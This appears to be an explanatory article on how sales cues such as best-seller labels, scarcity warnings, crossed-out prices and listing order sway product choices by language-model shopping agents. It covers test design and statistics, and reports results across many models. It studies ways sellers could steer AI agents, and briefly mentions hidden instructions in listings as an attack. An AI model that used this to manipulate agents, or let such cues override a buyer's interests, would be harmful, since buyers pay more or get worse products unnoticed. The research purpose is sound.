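# How sales cues affect product choice by language model agents

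## AI agents that buy, and the sales cues they meet

Columbia Business School defines an AI shopping agent as a program that browses, compares and buys products online for a person. The program is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. In a shop, those tools let it view products and choose one.

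Online shops have long used sales cues to steer human buyers, such as top placement on the page, low-stock warnings and crossed-out higher prices. In 2025 researchers began to publish experiments on whether the same cues steer AI agents. Typically they offer an agent products that are about equally good, change only how the shop presents them, and count how often the agent picks each one. The results matter to buyers, who may pay more or get a worse product without noticing, and to sellers, who may start writing their listings for AI agents.

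### From a request to a basket

A user might ask an agent to buy a good electric kettle for under $40. This request leaves almost everything open, including the shop, the brand and what "good" means. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that a user who had to spell out every detail might as well do the shopping. A user who delegates therefore relies on the agent to make decisions that don't depend on superficial cues or the order of a list.

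The agent searches, opens a few product pages and reads them. In the test shop that Cherep and colleagues use, it receives each page as trimmed HTML (the code behind a web page), covering only what would fit on the screen, without pictures. Before each action, the model writes out its reasoning and a short note for later. It then clicks, scrolls, types, switches to another tab or takes some other single action, and reads the result. It repeats these steps until a product is in the basket. The experiment stops there, whereas a real purchase continues to payment.

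An agent can pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card. The agent passes the delivery address to the shop, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

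When approving the purchase, the user sees the kettle the agent chose, but not the ones it rejected or the labels shown with them. The user can spot a wrong item or an unexpected total, but would have to repeat the comparison to find out whether something had skewed it.

### What agents can buy in late 2026

Checkout inside AI assistants has already failed once and come back. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). It began with US sellers on Etsy, and more than a million merchants on Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops, were to follow. But on 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools (Retail Systems, *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). That same month,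 OpenAI dropped the feature and turned to helping people find products, using catalogues supplied by retailers such as Target and Best Buy (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout*, 2026).

Google followed on 15 October 2026, when it launched Universal Cart in the United States, a shopping basket with built-in payment inside Google Search and the Gemini assistant. Canada, Australia and the UK are next on its roadmap, but the EU is not (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*). The first shops to accept direct payment include Nike, Sephora, Target, Walmart and Wayfair, and users can instead transfer the basket to the shop's own site (Infobae, 2026, *Google lanzó un carrito de compras con IA*). Canada got direct checkout on 4 November, with the retailer remaining the seller of record (Search Engine Journal, 2026, *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout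 To AI Mode In Canada*). By 1 December, shoppers in Australia and India could also pay inside AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*).

In Google's cart, the person still adds the products. ChatGPT Wallet goes further by letting OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, handle a purchase from request to checkout. So far it is available only to adults in the US who subscribe to the costly Pro plan. OpenAI expects users will later be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Google plans a similar agent, Gemini Spark, which would take a brand, a model and a maximum price and then buy with no human step, according to Infobae. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za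 zakupy* (2026) reports that Walmart announced in October that customers would be able to let an agent spend up to a set limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, though approval of every purchase would remain the default. The same article cites a survey by the security company Okta in which only 31% of respondents would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked.

Large parts of the market remain closed to AI agents. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon has its own shopping tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me (Digital Trends, *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*). United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. Demand for these agents is hard to judge. The Indian Express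 puts Muse's users at more than 10 million, but the delivery and ride companies DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents.

For now, the agent compares the products and a person usually gives the final approval. Sales cues can influence that comparison.

### Cues, and where they come from

A *cue* is a feature of a product's presentation, such as a "best seller" label, that may sway a choice without changing the product or its price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) covers the simplest kind, single sentences that a seller can place in a listing. Hidden text that orders the agent to do something, such as buy a particular kettle, is an attack and a matter for computer security.

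Some of the messages that Cherep and colleagues add to product pages are terms of sale more than cues. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a notice that the buyer cannot return the item both change what the buyer gets for the money, so an agent that responds to them may be choosing well. A true cue can also give a buyer some reason to prefer a product, as when experts really do recommend a kettle. A shift in choices therefore does not by itself prove that the agent made a mistake.

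Three cues recur in the experiments, and each has a history in research on people.

A *position effect* is a change in how often shoppers choose a product, caused by where or when they see it. If a kettle sells better from the top row than from the bottom row, at the same price and with the same text, the difference is a position effect. In *Order in Choice* (2009), Mantonakis and colleagues tested for position effects in people with a wine tasting. Participants tried two to five samples in sequence and named a favourite. All the samples in a sequence were the same wine, yet people tended to favour the first. Tasters who knew a lot about wine also tended to favour the last one when the sequence was long. Citing that study, Cherep and colleagues put the advantage of first place at around 30% in some two-item designs, and add that in other settings people favour the last item.

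A *scarcity cue* is a message that stock or time is limited, such as "only 3 left" under the kettle's price. The psychologist Robert Cialdini made scarcity one of the main principles of persuasion in his book *Influence* (1984). He describes an experiment in which people rated a biscuit from a nearly empty jar as more desirable than the same biscuit from a fuller one. Cialdini suggests that people use scarcity as a shortcut for judging quality, because things that are hard to get are often good, and that they also dislike losing the freedom to choose. The first explanation could plausibly apply to a model that learned from human writing, but it is much less clear what the second would mean for software.

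An *anchor* is a previously seen number that pulls an estimate or valuation towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They showed participants a spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

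In a shop, the usual anchor is a *reference price*, a higher former or list price shown beside the price charged, such as a crossed-out $79 next to a kettle that costs $39. Unlike the wheel's number, which plainly had nothing to do with the United Nations, a former price may be evidence of the kettle's quality or of how good the deal is. A shopper who prefers the discounted kettle could be responding to the anchor, to that information, or to both.

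Agents may not behave as people do, however. Psychologists often trace such habits in people to limited attention and memory. Cherep and colleagues argue that these limits cannot explain a language model's behaviour, because the model does not share them. They look for an explanation in the model's training data and the rewards used to train it.

### How equal are the products?

When an experimenter calls two products "equivalent", the word can cover three quite different arrangements. The kettles make the difference visible.

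| Grade | The two kettles on offer | What differs besides presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The same listing twice | Nothing |
| Matched | Two different kettles, both at $35 with 4.5 stars | Brand, design, description |
| Comparable | One at $35 with 4.4 stars, the other at $38 with 4.6 stars | Price and rating too |

A test can offer the agent *duplicate* products, so that differences between the products can't explain its choice. If the agent picks the left-hand of two identical kettle listings 95 times out of 100, the cause must be the position. The wine tasting was a test of this kind on people. Such a test shows that presentation affects choice, but not how much the effect could harm a buyer, who gets the same kettle either way. It also doesn't show that the effect is strong, because even a very weak influence could settle a choice between identical products the same way every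 time.

*Matched* products have the same price and rating, but the agent may still have a reason to prefer one, such as a steel kettle over a plastic one. A simple count of choices doesn't separate that preference from the effect of position or label. To separate them, experimenters swap the kettles' positions, or move the label from one to the other, and check whether the choice follows the position or label. If the agent picks the steel kettle in both positions, its preference for that kettle can explain the choice without a position effect.

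*Comparable* products come closest to ordinary shopping, where a cue competes with real differences. If "only 3 left" moves an agent from the $35 kettle to the $38 one, the cue has cost the buyer $3, though it also brought a slightly better rating. If the agent's choice doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the agent may have ignored the cue or the cue may have influenced it less than the price gap did. "Comparable" can also be a loose standard. In the comparable pairs of Cherep and colleagues, one product may cost up to 50% more than the other. They also run a stricter set, for which they choose pairs with equal ratings and overwrite the prices to match.

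### Two reports that seem to conflict

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such tests. Cherep and colleagues call language model agents "hypersensitive", meaning that cues affect the agents' choices far more than people's. Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional devices on four models and concluded in a Harvard Business Review article, *Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, that the traditional tactics are largely ineffective. The economist Alex Imas made a similar claim in May 2026, when he previewed work with two colleagues in a post that circulates as *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents* (2026). He wrote that most of the techniques on which firms have spent millions "don't work with AI agents".

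Part of the disagreement may be about what it means for a sales cue to work. Sabbah and Acar report that scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects, which a marketer would count as failure. But an agent that avoids a kettle because of a stock warning is still responding to the warning. A user who wanted the products compared on their merits is no better served than if the agent had rushed to buy the kettle.

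The designs also differ. The pairs in the "hypersensitive" research were close enough in value for a small push to tip the choice. In *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) registered an experiment in which the marketing device always promotes the worse of two simple lotteries, so an agent that follows it gives up expected money. An agent could easily follow a label when two kettles are equally good but ignore it when the labelled kettle is plainly worse. The models differ too. The 17 that Cherep and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and results varied widely even among them.

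## How a controlled test of product choice works

To test whether a cue affects an agent's choices, an experimenter compares what the agent chooses in a shop that shows the cue with what it chooses in the same shop without it. If nothing else changes, any difference beyond chance is due to the cue. In the simplest case, the shop lists the same $40 kettle twice, as A and as B. All the numbers about these kettles are invented to show the method. Results from real models appear with the name of the study.

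### Six versions of one page

The experimenter prepares three *arms*, or versions of the test: no cue, the cue on A, and the cue on B. Each arm runs in both orders, with A shown first in half of the trials and B first in the other half, which makes six different pages. In each trial, the agent starts afresh, with no memory of earlier trials, and picks one kettle. After 100 trials on each page, the results might look like this:

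| Arm | Picks of A when A is first | Picks of A when B is first | A's share over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| Cue on A | 82 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 64% |
| Cue on B | 54 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 36% |

The no-cue arm shows how the agent chooses when the listings differ only in position. This agent picks whichever kettle comes first 70 times in 100. An experimenter who ran only the page with the cue on A and A in first place would see 82 picks of A in 100. Compared with an even split, that would suggest the cue added 32 percentage points, but position alone accounts for 20 of them.

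Putting the cue on A raises A's share over both orders from 50% to 64%, so the cue adds 14 percentage points. The arm with the cue on B checks that this gain comes from the cue and not from something about A. If the listings are perfect duplicates, a cued A in first place and a cued B in first place should produce the same page. A gap between the two arms would therefore reveal a difference the experimenter overlooked, such as a product number or a web address. The arm with the cue on B is essential when A and B are different products, as in the experiments of Cherep and colleagues, who use the same three arms.

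Trials from different arms should be interleaved in time, because a provider can replace a model partway through the test. During the experiments in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row of a product page, while the release favoured the top row. If the cue had appeared only after the replacement, this difference in row preference could have been mistaken for an effect of the cue.

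Even with all six pages, an experimenter needs a placebo to separate the effect of a cue's meaning from the effect of an extra sentence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* includes a sentence stating that each unit has a serial number printed on its housing, which gives a buyer almost no reason to prefer it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the headphones with that sentence over matched headphones without it in 99% of trials. The smaller GPT-4o mini picked them in 50%. A high choice rate for a "best-selling" claim on GPT-4o would therefore be weak evidence that popularity had persuaded the model. A fairer comparison adds a placebo sentence of the same length to the other product.

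When a cue has no effect, the experimenter also has to rule out that the agent missed it. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight listings that were identical except that one cost slightly less. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed to pick the cheaper one about a quarter of the time, and with a 10% discount about 7% of the time. In some of the failures across models, the model explained its choice as if all eight listings were the same. An agent that overlooks a price difference may also overlook a label on the same page, so its failure to respond to the label is weak evidence that the label wouldn't affect its choice if noticed.

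### The swap test

A *swap test* shows the agent the same pair of products in both orders. This matters because counting choices by product can completely hide a position effect.

Consider an agent that picks the first listing in 95 of 100 trials, whichever kettle is there. When A comes first, A gets 95 picks and B gets 5. When B comes first, A gets 5 and B gets 95. Over the 200 trials each kettle has 100 picks, or a 50% share, exactly what an agent choosing at random would be expected to produce. The orders have to be kept apart to tell the two agents from each other:

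| Agent | Picks of A when A is first | Picks of A when B is first | A's share | Share of the first listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows position | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 50% | 95% |
| Prefers kettle A | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95% | 50% |
| Chooses at random | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 | about 50% | about 50% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, behaves much like the agent in the top row. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, it picked the first option in about 97% of trials. This preference left almost no room for a cue to change its choice. Its share for the cued product stayed between 50% and 57% for nearly every cue, even for a claim of 100,000 customers that won every trial with the six other models in the comparison. Those shares alone would make Llama-3.1-8B look the most resistant to marketing, but the test can't show how it would respond to cues without its preference for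 the first option.

A test also needs to define "first", which can mean the top of a list, the left of a screen, or whatever the agent saw earliest. In the setup of Cherep and colleagues, the agent starts on the right-hand browser tab, so it always views the product on the right first. Their position effect therefore combines screen position and viewing order, which can't be separated using their data.

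### Percentage points and their margin of error

The simplest measure of a cue is the difference between two choice rates, in percentage points. Because agents vary from run to run, each rate also needs a *standard error*, which measures how far it would typically stray by chance if the experimenter repeated the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the choice rate and n the number of trials:

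standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 50% over 100 trials, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so an agent with no preference will usually pick product A between 40 and 60 times in 100. A count of 57 therefore does not show a preference. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,500 trials.

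The difference between two arms is affected by chance variation in both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two arms' squared standard errors. Each arm of the kettle test has 200 trials, so the standard error of the 14-point effect is a little under 5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 23 points.

When products differ in several respects at once, a regression can estimate the effect of each difference separately. Cherep and colleagues use a linear regression in which each product in each trial gets a row, marked 1 if the agent chose it and 0 if not. The regression estimates how much a product's chance of being chosen rises when it is viewed first, is cheaper, has a higher rating or carries the cue. It compares only products that appeared in the same trial. A coefficient of 0.14 on the cue means that the cue raises the chance of being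 chosen by 14 percentage points.

Percentage points are easy to read, but the number a cue adds depends on how often the agent picks the product without it. In the kettle table, the cue adds 16 points when A is in second place (from 30 to 46 picks) and 12 when A is in first place (from 70 to 82). If an agent already picks A 95 times in 100, no cue can add more than 5 points. A smaller increase can therefore mean either a weaker cue or a higher starting rate.

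### The conditional logit

The *conditional logit*, which the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974, deals with this by giving every option a score. The score adds up the option's features, each multiplied by a coefficient that the experimenter estimates from the choices. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. For two kettles it is:

probability of A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

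Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. With more products, the denominator has one term for each. Anything the kettles have in common cancels out, so only the difference between their scores matters.

If the kettles are identical except that A has a cue with a coefficient of 1, the scores differ by 1. The agent then picks A with probability 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73%. A coefficient of 3 gives 20.1 ÷ 21.1, or 95%, and a coefficient of 0 gives 50%.

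Two coefficients, 0.85 for first place and 0.7 for the cue, reproduce the whole kettle table. With the cue on A and A first, A leads by 0.85 + 0.7 = 1.55, which gives 82%. With the cue on A and B first, A trails by 0.15, which gives 46%. The cue adds the same 0.7 in both cases, but the gains are 12 and 16 points because A starts from a different position in each.

Allouah and colleagues fit a conditional logit to choices from pages of eight products. Each product's score depends on its position, labels, rating, price and number of reviews, plus a constant that accounts for its brand and design. A typical product on such a page might have a 10% chance of being chosen, and a cue with a coefficient of 1 would raise that to about 23%, a gain of 13 points compared with 23 in the two-kettle case. An equally strong cue can therefore have different percentage-point effects in studies that offer different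 numbers of products.

Linear and logit methods can lead to the same conclusions. When Cherep and colleagues reran their analysis with a logit, the effects correlated at about 0.93 with those from the linear regression.

The logit can't produce a finite estimate when an agent always makes the same choice, a problem statisticians call *separation*. If an agent picks the cued kettle in 100 of 100 trials, the fitting procedure looks for the coefficient that makes those choices most probable. The probability of 100 cued choices in a row is 0.8% with a coefficient of 3, 51% with a coefficient of 5, and 99.5% with a coefficient of 10. Every larger coefficient fits a little better, so the estimate keeps rising until the software stops.

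One remedy is to penalise extreme estimates, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* does in an analysis of combined cues. The penalised estimate is finite but depends heavily on how long the experiment ran. The standard version gives a coefficient of about 5.3 for 100 picks out of 100 and about 7.6 for 1,000 out of 1,000, though the agent behaved identically in both. The usual standard error formula for a proportion also fails, because it returns zero. A lower limit on the agent's true rate is a safer summary. An agent with a true rate of 97% would produce 100 straight picks about one time in twenty, so the data can't exclude a rate that low.

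### Putting a price on a cue

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to raise the cued kettle's price until the agent's choices start to vary again. This leads to the *price equivalent*, the extra price an agent will accept for a product because it carries a cue.

The price equivalent follows from the logit in a few steps. Take the cue coefficient of 0.7 from the kettle example and add an invented coefficient of −2 on the natural logarithm of price. Using the logarithm means that equal percentage increases count equally, whether the kettle costs $40 or $400. Now multiply the price of the cued kettle by some factor, λ:

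1. The cue raises the kettle's score by 0.7, and the higher price lowers it by 2 × ln(λ).
2. The two cancel when 2 × ln(λ) = 0.7, so ln(λ) = 0.35.
3. That makes λ = e^0.35, or about 1.42.

The agent picks the cued kettle half of the time when it is priced about 42% higher than the plain one, or roughly $57 against $40, with both display orders weighted equally. In general, this price ratio is e^(c/|p|), where c is the cue coefficient and p is the price coefficient. Allouah and colleagues calculate their price equivalents this way.

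*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the same quantity directly. The experimenters raise the cued product's price in steps, from equal prices to 26% more, and find the premium at which the model chooses it half the time. At each step, the cue appears equally often on each product and in each position. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones described as "our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials, and headphones with the serial-number sentence in 99% of trials. But it stopped favoring the headphones with the serial number when they cost about 2% more, whereas it favored the best-seller until the premium reached about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair. When the other headphones carried a dull sentence of similar length, the best-seller claim was still worth a premium of nearly 11%, so most of its effect came from its content.

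A price equivalent depends on how strongly the cue affects the agent's choices and how sensitive the agent is to price. If the price coefficient in the kettle example were −0.5 instead of −2, the same cue would support a price four times as high. Amazon's small Nova Micro model kept favouring the best-seller headphones at more than double the price, but much of this apparent effect of the cue was indifference to price. When the experimenters offered it two otherwise identical products with no cue, it picked the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Comparisons between models therefore need to include this price test without a cue.

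Averaging over positions can also mislead. For GPT-4o, the sentence "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth about 7% when the cued product came first and nothing when it came second, but the combined figure was 1.3%.

### Randomness and repeated trials

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the model favours the most likely word. If a model that answers with a single letter gives kettle A a probability of 55%, it will pick A about 55 times in 100 at a temperature of 1, about 88 times at 0.1, and every time at 0. A low temperature can therefore make a slight preference look near-total.

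Cherep and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 where they could, but ran OpenAI's reasoning models at 1. *A Cue's Hidden Price* uses 0.7. Some of the differences between models and studies may come from these settings. An agent that reasons at length samples many tokens before it chooses, so the arithmetic for a one-letter answer no longer applies exactly. For one-letter answers, temperature does not change price equivalents, because lowering it multiplies the cue and price coefficients by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

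Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results. In his example with true-or-false questions, lowering it from 1 to 0 triples the smallest achievable variance in scores, because the model then always gives its more probable answer, even when that answer is only slightly more probable. If the model answers in one word, he recommends reading its probabilities directly, which would show the 55% without sampling any answers. Otherwise, the experimenter should collect several answers to each question.

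Repeated trials with the same page show only how the agent treats that page. If an agent sees the page 100 times, the standard error of 5 points is correct for that agent and page, but it doesn't indicate how the agent would treat a different pair of kettles. For a claim about kettles in general, the number of pairs matters at least as much as the number of trials.

The cost of ignoring this can be large. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish for the *design effect*, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance:

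design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of trials per pair, and ρ measures how similar the results within a pair are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *A Cue's Hidden Price* runs 24 trials for each of six pairs at each price, 144 in all. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 12.5, and the 144 trials would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Near a 50% choice rate, the standard error would grow from 4 percentage points to 15.

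The usual correction is a *clustered* standard error, which treats all trials on the same pair as one group. When Miller applied it to a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error tripled. Extra repeats soon stop helping, because some of the variance comes from which questions the test happens to include. In one of his examples, even unlimited repeats of each question would reduce the variance by no more than two-thirds.

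Clustering needs many groups, and *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50. With fewer, the margins tend to be too narrow. *A Cue's Hidden Price* acknowledges that its six pairs are far too few, and the price equivalent of the best-seller claim ranged from 10% on one pair to more than 26% on another. Cherep and colleagues have 50 pairs in each set of experiments, but they group their trials by product category and by the text of the cue. They tested only ten texts, so their margins may also be too narrow.

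### Names, requests and wordings

Matched products need names, and a familiar name can decide the choice before any cue appears. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave a model sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. If names didn't matter, the model would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time. It did so in all 670 valid trials. If the real brand had also carried a "best seller" label, an experimenter could have wrongly credited the label for the result. A label on an invented brand might have seemed useless because the model so strongly preferred the real one. Using invented names for every product reduces this problem, and experimenters can detect much of the remaining bias by moving the cue from one product to the other.

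The wording of the request to the agent can also create an effect. Cherep and colleagues tell the agent to put "the best product" in the basket, and Allouah and colleagues ask it to explain what made its choice superior. If the products are two identical kettles, neither is best, so an agent that takes such a request literally has to find a difference, and the cue is the only one on the page. *A Cue's Hidden Price* accepts only "Left" or "Right", so "either" would count as no answer. It also excludes Amazon's Nova Pro model because 21% of that model's replies contained no usable choice. If some of those replies pointed out that the products were equally good, the exclusion removed the most accurate answers.

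A forced choice shows what sways the agent when it has to pick. To find out whether the agent would otherwise report a tie, the experimenter must offer "no difference" as an answer. It also helps to vary the wording of the request. Across four phrasings of the same task, the price equivalent of the best-seller claim on GPT-4o ranged from about 10% to 18%, but the audit's four popularity claims kept the same order of strength. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

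The wording of the cue matters even more than the wording of the request. For GPT-4o, "A popular choice" was worth less than 1% of the price, while a claim to be the number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21%. Both cues appeal to popularity, so studies that each tested only one of them would reach opposite conclusions. The relevance of the source also matters. A recommendation from "audio experts" added about 2% to the acceptable price of a coffee machine, while one from "coffee experts" added about 22%. Among the ten messages that Cherep and colleagues tested, effects ranged from negligible to more than 50 points, and the strongest message attributed the recommendation to the review site Wirecutter.

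The stock warnings used in tests have been less varied. The main comparison in *A Cue's Hidden Price* uses one sentence, "Only a few left in stock", and the paper cautions that a weak result for that sentence doesn't show that a model is immune to scarcity. A firmer conclusion would require testing many warnings and treating each wording as one case in a sample, like each pair of kettles.

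## Choices between two matched products

When an agent chooses between two products, it has to reject one to take the other, so even a slight influence shows up in how often each is chosen. Cherep and colleagues recorded more than 80,000 choices by 17 models, nearly all between two products. They published the results in 2025 and presented them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts each web page and edits it before the agent receives it. It can overwrite a price or insert a line of text, so the researchers can run experiments on an existing shop instead of building one.

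### The ABxLab experiment

The researchers wrote ten messages, two for each of five types of influence:

| Type | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Highly recommended by leading experts in the field | Wirecutter's top pick in the category |
| Social proof | Best seller | Purchased by 50,000+ customers |
| Scarcity | Available only for the next hour | Limited edition |
| Drawback | Newer version available | Final sale, no returns |
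| Incentive | Free shipping | Buy 1 Get 1 Free |

The message appears under the title of the first product, under the title of the second, or not at all. Ten messages, 50 pairs of products and three placements make 1,500 trials for each model. Cherep and colleagues ran these trials at three levels of matching:

- **Comparable pairs:** ratings differ by up to 10 points out of 100, and prices by up to 50%.
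- **Equal ratings:** a new set of pairs has identical ratings, but prices still differ by up to 50%.
- **Equal ratings and prices:** the pairs are the same as in the previous set, but the software overwrites the prices to make them equal.

The matched products in the last set still differ in name and description, and they can differ in number of reviews because the matching rules ignore it. To limit stray cues, the researchers used a language model to remove products whose titles already contained phrases such as "top-rated".

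The cue effect is the cued product's share of choices minus the other product's share, so an effect of 20 points means a split of 60 to 40. The kettle whose share rose from 50% to 64% would score 28 points on this scale, because the other kettle's share fell to 36%. Each model's cue effect is an average over all ten messages. A drawback counts as a cue in favour of the other product.

### Cue effects grow as other differences disappear

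The table gives the effects in points. A negative number in the last column means the model favoured the product it viewed second. "ns" marks results that do not differ significantly from zero.

| Model | Cue, comparable pairs | Cue, equal ratings | Cue, equal ratings and prices | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 | −39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 | −13.6 |
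| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 | −5.1 ns |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 | −4.1 ns |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.9 | 44.4 | 41.5 | −34.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7 | 29.1 | 38.9 | −17.9 |
| o4 Mini | 8.5 | 20.7 | 38.5 | −15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.8 | 35.4 | −50.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.8 | 18.7 | 25.2 | −27.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 ns | 1.9 ns | 11.8 | −50.5 |
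| GPT-5 Nano | 3.7 ns | 7.0 | 11.7 | −43.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 ns | 2.4 ns | 9.7 | −12.8 ns |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 6.2 ns | 8.7 ns | 8.5 ns |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 ns | −2.0 ns | 0.0 ns | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 ns | −8.0 | −5.7 ns | −42.7 |

For GPT-5, the average cue effect rose from 13.4 points in comparable pairs to 21.7 when ratings were equal, and to 53.3 when prices were equal too. If the products were otherwise evenly balanced, the cued one would have won about 57%, 61% and 77% of choices. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the effect rose from 7.7 to 18.7 and then 48.4. Claude Sonnet 4 started much higher, at 37.2, and rose to 43.8 and then 55.9. The move to equal prices gives the cleanest comparison because only the prices change, while the move to equal ratings also brings in new pairs.

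The effects of ratings and price help explain this rise. In comparable pairs, 15 of the 17 models significantly favoured the higher-rated product, by 21 to 81 points. When ratings were equal, most models relied much more on price. The preference for the cheaper product rose from 15.2 to 83.3 points for o3 and from 30.2 to 93.2 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When the software also equalised the prices, no model significantly favoured the originally cheaper product, so the agents had been responding to the displayed price rather than to some other quality that cheaper products share.

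Cherep and colleagues infer a rough order of priority, with ratings first, price second and cues third. GPT-4.1 Mini is an exception. It responded to cues about as strongly when prices differed (44.4 points) as when they were equal (41.5), and it did not favour the cheaper product.

Matching the products in other ways also doesn't guarantee that the cue will determine the choice. Llama 4 Maverick, which had followed price closely, showed a cue effect of only 9.7 points in fully matched pairs and no significant preference for either position. Most of its choices must have been due to something else, perhaps names and descriptions, perhaps chance. Its small cue effect is therefore weak evidence that it judges products better than GPT-5 does.

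The presence of a price gap mattered more than its size. In a further experiment with a wider range of prices, agents favoured a product once it was clearly cheaper, but cutting its price further had little effect. This may be why a cue has much more influence when prices are exactly equal, since even a modest gap gives the agent a simple rule to follow.

A smaller test with three unmatched products instead of two produced similar results for six models. The cue effect was 25.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.5 for GPT-5, somewhat lower than in comparable pairs. Ratings had the largest effect, at 74 to 98 points.

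### The lean towards the second product

Viewing order also had a larger effect when the products were more closely matched. Only four models responded significantly to it in comparable pairs, but 13 did in both matched sets, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the second product by 2.0 points in comparable pairs, 10.5 points when ratings were equal, and 47.4 points when both ratings and prices were equal. In the last case, it chose the second product about 74% of the time.

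The task itself may have encouraged the agent to choose the second product. After reading that product's page, the agent can buy it without leaving the tab, but must switch back to the other tab to buy the first. The instructions also tell the agent to avoid redundant actions and warn that repeating an action lowers its chance of success. An agent that finds no difference between the products therefore has a practical reason to buy the second. The experiment doesn't separate this convenience from a preference for whatever the agent saw last, and neither explanation applies directly to a page that lists all the products together.

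GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, did the opposite. It favoured the first product by 88.8 points in comparable pairs and by about 92 points in both matched sets, where it bought the first product about 96% of the time. Ratings, prices and cues had almost no effect on its choices. An agent that put the first product it opened into the basket without using the second page would produce the same numbers. As with Llama-3.1-8B, a preference this strong leaves almost no room to measure a cue's effect.

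### Scarcity messages and the Wirecutter endorsement

The averages combine ten messages whose effects differed greatly. The Wirecutter endorsement had the largest effect at every level of matching, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller message. The most responsive models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, chose the product with the Wirecutter endorsement almost every time.

Neither scarcity message ranked in the top three of the ten messages. One set a deadline ("available only for the next hour") and urged the agent to buy now. The other called the product "a limited edition". In pairs with equal ratings and prices, all ten messages, including these two, shifted the average choice by a statistically significant amount. Cherep and colleagues chart the effects of individual messages but don't list exact figures for these two, so their rank is more certain than the size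 of their effects.

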